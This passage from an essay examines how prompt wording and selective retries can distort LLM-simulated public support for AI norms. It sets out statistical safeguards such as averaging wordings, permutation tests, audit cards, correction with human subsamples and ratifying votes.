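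Now suppose the organisers use the same prompts for the rule "Chatbots should discourage children from becoming attached to them", and 75 people wrote in favour of it, 15 had mixed views and 10 were against it. If the probabilities for each type of view are the same as before, expected support is 76.8% with the "accept" prompt and 70.3% with the "support" prompt. The wording still changes the figure by more than six points, but expected support is a large majority with either prompt.

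### Cheap and private retries

Pollsters could influence results through their choice of words before prompt writers could. In Rugg's experiment, the gap between the "forbid" and "not allow" wordings was 21 points. A campaign that wants a favourable poll can choose a question likely to produce one.

Trying another prompt is much cheaper than running another survey. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023), researchers spent about $18 on simulated answers from GPT-3.5 and estimated that a human survey with over 50,000 responses would cost at least 1,000 times as much. At that price, trying 20 prompts on 100 participants would cost less than a dollar. Long participant records or a more expensive model would raise the cost, but it would usually still be far below that of a new human survey.

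A prompt writer can also pick a favourable wording more reliably than a pollster can. A pollster can test two questions on small groups before the main survey, but if each group has 100 people, the difference between their results has a standard error of about seven points, so a five-point advantage for one wording could easily be chance. The pollster must then put the chosen question to new people, who may answer differently. A prompt writer can run every version of the prompt on the participants the consultation will report on, see the exact result of each, and publish the most favourable one.

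The public can usually see the wording of a poll but not of a prompt. Pew publishes its questions, answer options and instructions for rotating them. When it removed a definition of AI from one question in 2026, it printed the old wording in a footnote. If a prompt writer changes the prompt, the published AI norm stays the same, and readers have no sign of the change.

This difference comes from disclosure rather than from the use of people or models, since a pollster can hide a question and a consultation can publish its prompt. Even when both are published, a prediction based on participant records can be harder to check than a poll. Anyone can put the poll question to a new sample, but checking the prediction also requires the records, which organisers may keep private.

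### Deliberate selection and honest choices

A dishonest prompt writer needs a norm with support close enough to 50% for a change of prompt to reverse the majority, and a way to find a prompt that does so. The writer also needs to hide the failed attempts and avoid a later vote by real people. If predicted support varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 6 points, a writer with ten independent prompts to choose from would very probably find one that gives a majority to a norm with 46% support.

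A prompt writer who wants a particular result may sometimes get it without several attempts. For example, it is easy to guess that more people would "accept" a rule than "support" it. The effects of other choices, such as neutral wording or answer order, are harder to predict because they vary with the question and its format, so the writer would often have to try several prompts to find one that produces the result.

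An honest writer who chooses one reasonable prompt can also produce a false majority whenever support for a norm is close to 50% and no humans vote on it. With the same variation between prompts, the writer has a 25% chance of getting a predicted majority for a norm that only 46% of people support. The result then depends on the choice of prompt, but the writer doesn't control which way that choice shifts it. The same arbitrary choice could just as easily hide a real majority for another norm. Publishing the prompt would help critics but would not correct the result.

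A writer can also select results without meaning to. Suppose the writer expects the public to support a safety rule, but the model predicts only 46% support with the first prompt. The writer suspects a flaw in the prompt, rewrites it, gets 53% and stops. If the first result had been 53%, the writer might never have looked for a flaw. If each prompt independently has a 25% chance of producing a false majority, one such retry raises the chance to 44%. Readers who see only the final figure can't tell whether the writer selected it deliberately, selected it by accident or used the first prompt.

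The Axios case meets some of the conditions for deliberate selection. The majorities were small, the prompts were not public, and no human vote on the same question accompanied the result. It is not publicly known whether Aaru tried more than one prompt.

### When participants can overrule the model

Prompt writers lose much of their power if real participants hold a ratifying vote on the norms afterwards, as Fish and colleagues propose for high-stakes decisions. If a prompt makes a norm with 46% support appear to have a majority, the participants can reject it.

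A ratifying vote can reveal that a norm lacks the majority support predicted for it, but participants cannot vote for a popular norm if a prompt that underestimates its support has kept it off the ballot. In the illustration, organisers who used the "support" prompt might drop the rule about companion chatbots because its predicted support was only 47.5%. If 52% of participants actually supported the rule, they would never get to vote on it.

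## Which checks reveal or limit the effect of wording?

A ratifying vote takes participants' time, so organisers may first check the model itself. They can run several prompts to see how much the predictions depend on wording, but they need answers from real people to see whether the predictions are right.

### Averaging over many wordings

The simplest safeguard is to use several wordings and average the results. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) randomly assigned each simulated respondent one of three instructions and one of three persona formats, listed the traits in random order, and kept the same prompt for all 100 questions. This design also works as a split-ballot experiment, because researchers can compare the answers under each instruction.

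The nine combinations remove less error than nine unrelated prompts would, because they share three instructions and three formats. If the instruction and the format have independent effects, with variances σ_I² and σ_F², then

variance of the average = σ_I² ÷ 3 + σ_F² ÷ 3

If each effect has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an estimate from one randomly chosen prompt would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Averaging all nine prompts would reduce this to 3.3 points, while averaging nine unrelated prompts would reduce it to 1.9. Simulating more respondents with the same nine combinations would not reduce the 3.3 points.

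A consultation with participant records should run every wording for every participant. If it assigned wordings at random, two people who wrote the same thing could receive different predictions by chance.

*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) gives some evidence that combining prompts helps. Its baseline used a single prompt, which told Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as an average American adult. Over 300 draws per question, the model gave almost the same answer every time. The resulting distributions were further from the real ones than those of three ensemble methods, which combine several sets of answers. The test used one survey wave and did not isolate the effect of wording.

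Averaging across prompts doesn't remove a bias they all share, and such a bias can persist even when predictions correlate strongly with real results. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology.

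These experiments were also an easier case than counting approvals. The researchers estimated each effect by comparing simulated answers in different conditions, so a bias that raised the answers equally in all of them would cancel out. If a consultation reports that 53% of participants approve of a norm, there is no second condition to subtract, so the same bias would remain in that figure.

Averaging helps most when the sources make different mistakes. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

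### A test that counts wordings instead of personas

An average does not show whether two statements differ by more than wording alone would produce. Suppose organisers write several wordings of rule A and rule B and put them all to 50 personas. The sign test described earlier counts the personas that favour rule A. The result counts as a preference if the number is 33 or more, or 17 or fewer. Fifty coin flips would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time.

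The comparison with coin flips fails because all the personas see the same wordings. Suppose the two rules are equally popular, but rule A's wording sounds friendlier and gives each persona a 70% chance of favouring it. The expected count for rule A is then 35 out of 50, and the test will usually show a preference.

Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats each pair of wordings as one piece of evidence:

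1. Pair each wording of rule A with a wording of rule B. For each pair, calculate the difference in average support across all personas.
2. Average these differences.
3. Randomly swap the labels A and B within some pairs, which reverses the sign of those differences, and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of recalculated averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

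If the rules are equally popular, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so swapping the labels shows what wording alone could produce. Suppose six pairs give differences of 8, 5, −3, 6, 2 and −1 points, for an average of 2.8. Of the 64 ways to assign the signs, 12 give an average at least that far from zero. The p-value is therefore 12/64, or 0.19, which is weak evidence of a preference no matter how many personas were used.

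Only 5% of trials on the sneaker paraphrases should have shown a preference. Helm and Priebe found one in 31% to 72% of trials with the sign test, depending on the model, and in 2% to 8% with the permutation test. These figures are for 50 personas and exclude the model that always answered "yes".

They also measured how often the permutation test detected a difference between sneakers and boots. Both columns below use 50 personas and the same total number of model calls.

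| Model | 5 wordings, 20 repeats each | 20 wordings, 5 repeats each |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 90% |

Organisers should therefore add more wordings before more repeats. The first column is probably too favourable, because an exact test at the 5% level could never detect anything with five pairs. Five pairs allow only 32 sign patterns, and at least two of them match the original average in size, so an exact p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. Helm and Priebe estimated the p-value from random swaps, and either this approximation or rounding may explain the detections. They also state that adding enough personas guarantees detection with any number of wordings, but this fails with one pair because the p-value is always 1.

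The test controls for the wordings in one model's prompts. It doesn't show what people prefer, or even what another model would predict. For example, Mistral 8B favoured sneakers, while Qwen3-8B favoured boots. To test for a majority, organisers could use each wording's predicted support minus 50%, if they assume that wording effects are symmetric around their average. But if every prompt overstated support, the test could still find a majority where there is none.

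### Sensitivity reports and audit cards

Researchers can publish the result of every prompt they ran instead of one average. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Social Simulation Audit Card" for such reports and classifies the changes that researchers should test. Representation changes affect only how researchers describe a fixed simulation to the model, such as whether a persona is written in prose or as a list. Design changes alter the simulated system itself, such as how much of the past an agent can remember.

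To measure sensitivity, they change one component, hold the others fixed and compare the average outcomes over repeated runs:

sensitivity = |average outcome after the change − average outcome before it|

Repeated runs help separate the effect of a wording change from the model's randomness. Changing one component at a time can still miss interactions between components, which a multiverse analysis like that of Crainic and colleagues can reveal.

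Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be only as broad as the evidence for its robustness. If predicted support exceeds 50% with 11 of 12 prompts on one model, the organisers can report that this model predicted majority support with most of the prompts tested. They have no basis for extending the claim to other models, let alone for saying that most people approve.

The writer can still influence the result by choosing which prompts to report. If the writer privately tries 40 independent prompts for the norm with 46% support in the earlier example, about ten will show a majority. The writer could then publish only those ten as proof that the majority is robust to wording.

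An honest list of wordings can also be too narrow. All four of the similar instructions that Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl compared began with "You are a consistent survey respondent."

A list of paraphrases can also be too broad and include wordings that differ in meaning. Helm and Priebe let the surveyor decide which paraphrases are equivalent, and some of their own were not. In a consultation, one side might treat "accept" and "support" as the same question while the other side treats them as different questions, and no statistical test can settle that disagreement.

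Organisers can make it harder to tailor prompts to a result by publishing the list of prompts before running any of them and by letting critics add their own. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* took its three instructions from earlier studies, with some adjustments, which also makes tailoring harder.

### Consistency checks without a new survey

Contradictions among a model's predictions can reveal some errors without human answers for comparison. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three low-cost checks to rule out a model or prompt before anyone pays for a survey. The paper tests these checks on predictions of how harmful men and women would consider each of 160 claims. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

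The logical check compares a model's "average" opinion with its predictions for each group. If women rate a claim at 3 and men rate it at 4, the average of everyone must lie between those numbers:

average rating = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating, with q between 0 and 1

An average of 4.6 would require q to be 1.6, which is impossible. Neumann and colleagues used four prompts to ask for the average opinion. Mistral-Large failed the check on all four divisive topics with every prompt. Amazon's Titan passed with one of the four prompts on claims about Black Americans and with two on LGBTQ issues, so its result depended on the wording.

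Checking that total support lies between the groups' averages would catch little in a consultation where the model predicts each participant's approval separately, because the total is then the average of those predictions and always falls in that range. The organisers would have to ask the model for the total directly and compare its answer with that average.

The stability check repeats the same prompt after a model update. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans changed by 2.05 points. Even the ratings of harmless control claims, such as "A circle is round", changed significantly between June and the following January. This check can reveal a change in the model, but it may miss bad wording, because a badly worded prompt can also give stable results.

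The last check is to compare the predictions with what researchers already expect. Neumann and colleagues expected men and women to differ on abortion claims but not on the control claims. No model met both expectations. GPT-4 predicted almost no difference on either (0.07 points on abortion and 0.00 on the controls). The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted significant differences on both (2.09 points on abortion and 0.25 on the controls).

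For a new AI norm, organisers may not know which groups are likely to disagree. If they discard every prompt that gives a surprising result, they may end up presenting their own assumptions as public opinion. A model could also pass all three checks and still overstate everyone's approval by ten points.

### Correcting predictions with real ratings

Organisers need some human answers to the same statements to detect a bias shared by all the prompts. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour. If organisers collect real ratings from a random subsample, they can correct the total even if the simulation is inaccurate.

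Suppose a consultation has N participants and n of them, chosen at random, rate the statement themselves. If fᵢ is the predicted approval of participant i and yᵢ is that person's real answer, with 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, the organisers can estimate support as

corrected support = average of fᵢ over all N participants + average of (yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n who answered

The second average estimates how far the predictions are off. If a prompt overstates everyone's approval by eight points, this average will be about −8 points and cancel the error.

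The correction also shrinks the difference between prompts. In the earlier illustration, the "accept" prompt predicted 55.5% support for companion chatbots and the "support" prompt predicted 47.5%. Suppose a consultation with thousands of participants has the same mix of views, and 200 of them answer one approval question. After correction, the two estimates would typically differ by about 0.3 points instead of eight. The remaining difference arises only because the 200 people may not have exactly the same mix of views as the rest.

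The correction works less well if the organisers first turn each probability into a yes or no. Those two prompts then give 70% and 40% support, and the corrected figures would still typically differ by about three points.

Predictions can also make a small human sample more informative, but only if they are accurate. If yes/no predictions err equally often in both directions and N is much larger than n, the standard error of corrected support is about √(error rate ÷ n). The table assumes 200 real ratings of a statement that splits people almost evenly.

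| Accuracy of yes/no predictions | Standard error | Human ratings needed for the same precision without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 90% | 2.2 points | 500 |
| 95% | 1.6 points | 1,000 |

If the predictions are 75% accurate, they add nothing, and the organisers could report the 200 real ratings alone. If they are 90% accurate, a norm with 46% support has about a 4% chance of appearing to have a majority, compared with 13% from the 200 ratings alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several estimators of this general type improve precision in experiments, and provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human data and predictions.

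One template in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the model examples of how similar respondents answered the same question and tells it to consider them. The examples may improve the predictions, but the prompt writer still chooses how to present them, and nothing guarantees that the errors cancel. The organisers would need to keep some real ratings out of the prompt to correct the predictions.

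The correction has to use ratings of each statement, because a model can overstate support for one and understate it for another. Newly drafted statements therefore need new ratings. The subsample must also be random, because if only enthusiastic participants return to rate a statement, the correction will move predicted support towards their views.

### The ratifying vote

Fish and colleagues propose a ratifying vote. The vote offers more protection if participants rate the selected slate alongside statements they wrote themselves, because those statements give them alternatives that no model drafted or filtered.

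The vote protects against prediction errors of any size or direction because the final count does not use the predictions. Fish and colleagues' proof of representation requires exact ratings. A model cannot supply these, but if everyone rates every statement on the ballot, the organisers can rerun the selection process on the real ratings. The guarantee described earlier then covers every statement on the ballot, with no loss from prediction errors, even if every statement the model drafted is bad.

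A vote on five statements by 100 participants requires 500 ratings. Adding one statement from each participant raises the total to 10,500. The organisers could instead ask each person to rate the original five and only ten of the added statements, for 1,500 ratings in total, but each added statement would receive only about ten ratings. If opinion were evenly split, the standard error of a statement's estimated support would be about 16 percentage points. That is small enough to find promising statements for a second round but too large to settle a close result.

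In Fish and colleagues' second survey, 84 of the 100 people said that the statement they were matched to captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". These real ratings are strong evidence for the slate as a whole, but they don't show that a majority approved of any single statement.

A vote by a small sample can also misjudge the wider public. If 46% of the public approves of a norm, a random sample of 100 people will show majority approval about 18% of the time. This is only slightly lower than the 25% chance with one random prompt in the earlier calculation. Sampling 1,000 people reduces the chance to about 0.5%, but adding simulated people does not reduce the error from the prompt.

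Whoever writes the ballot still has some influence, because the choice between wordings such as "forbid" and "not allow" matters, but participants can read the ballot and object to it.

The vote also cannot select a good statement that neither the model nor a participant proposed. Fish and colleagues found that drafting statements was harder than predicting ratings. When they asked GPT-4o in a single call for a statement that a given number of participants would rate highly, the statement changed too little as that number changed. The model struggled to identify people who might agree, so the researchers had it rate each participant on 50 features and then grouped participants with a clustering method. The wording of those features and of the drafting prompt can therefore affect which compromises people consider.

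Better predictions would not fully solve this problem. Fish and colleagues prove that for 100 participants and a slate of five statements, even with perfect predictions, no process can guarantee representation if each drafting call covers at most 16 people. The model may keep returning statements that suit those few people and never produce one with broad support.

Organisers can estimate how many popular drafts the model discards by putting a random sample of the rejected drafts on the ballot. If the model rejected 100 drafts and 3 of 20 chosen at random won a majority, about 15 of the 100 probably had majority support. This check covers only statements that somebody has already written.
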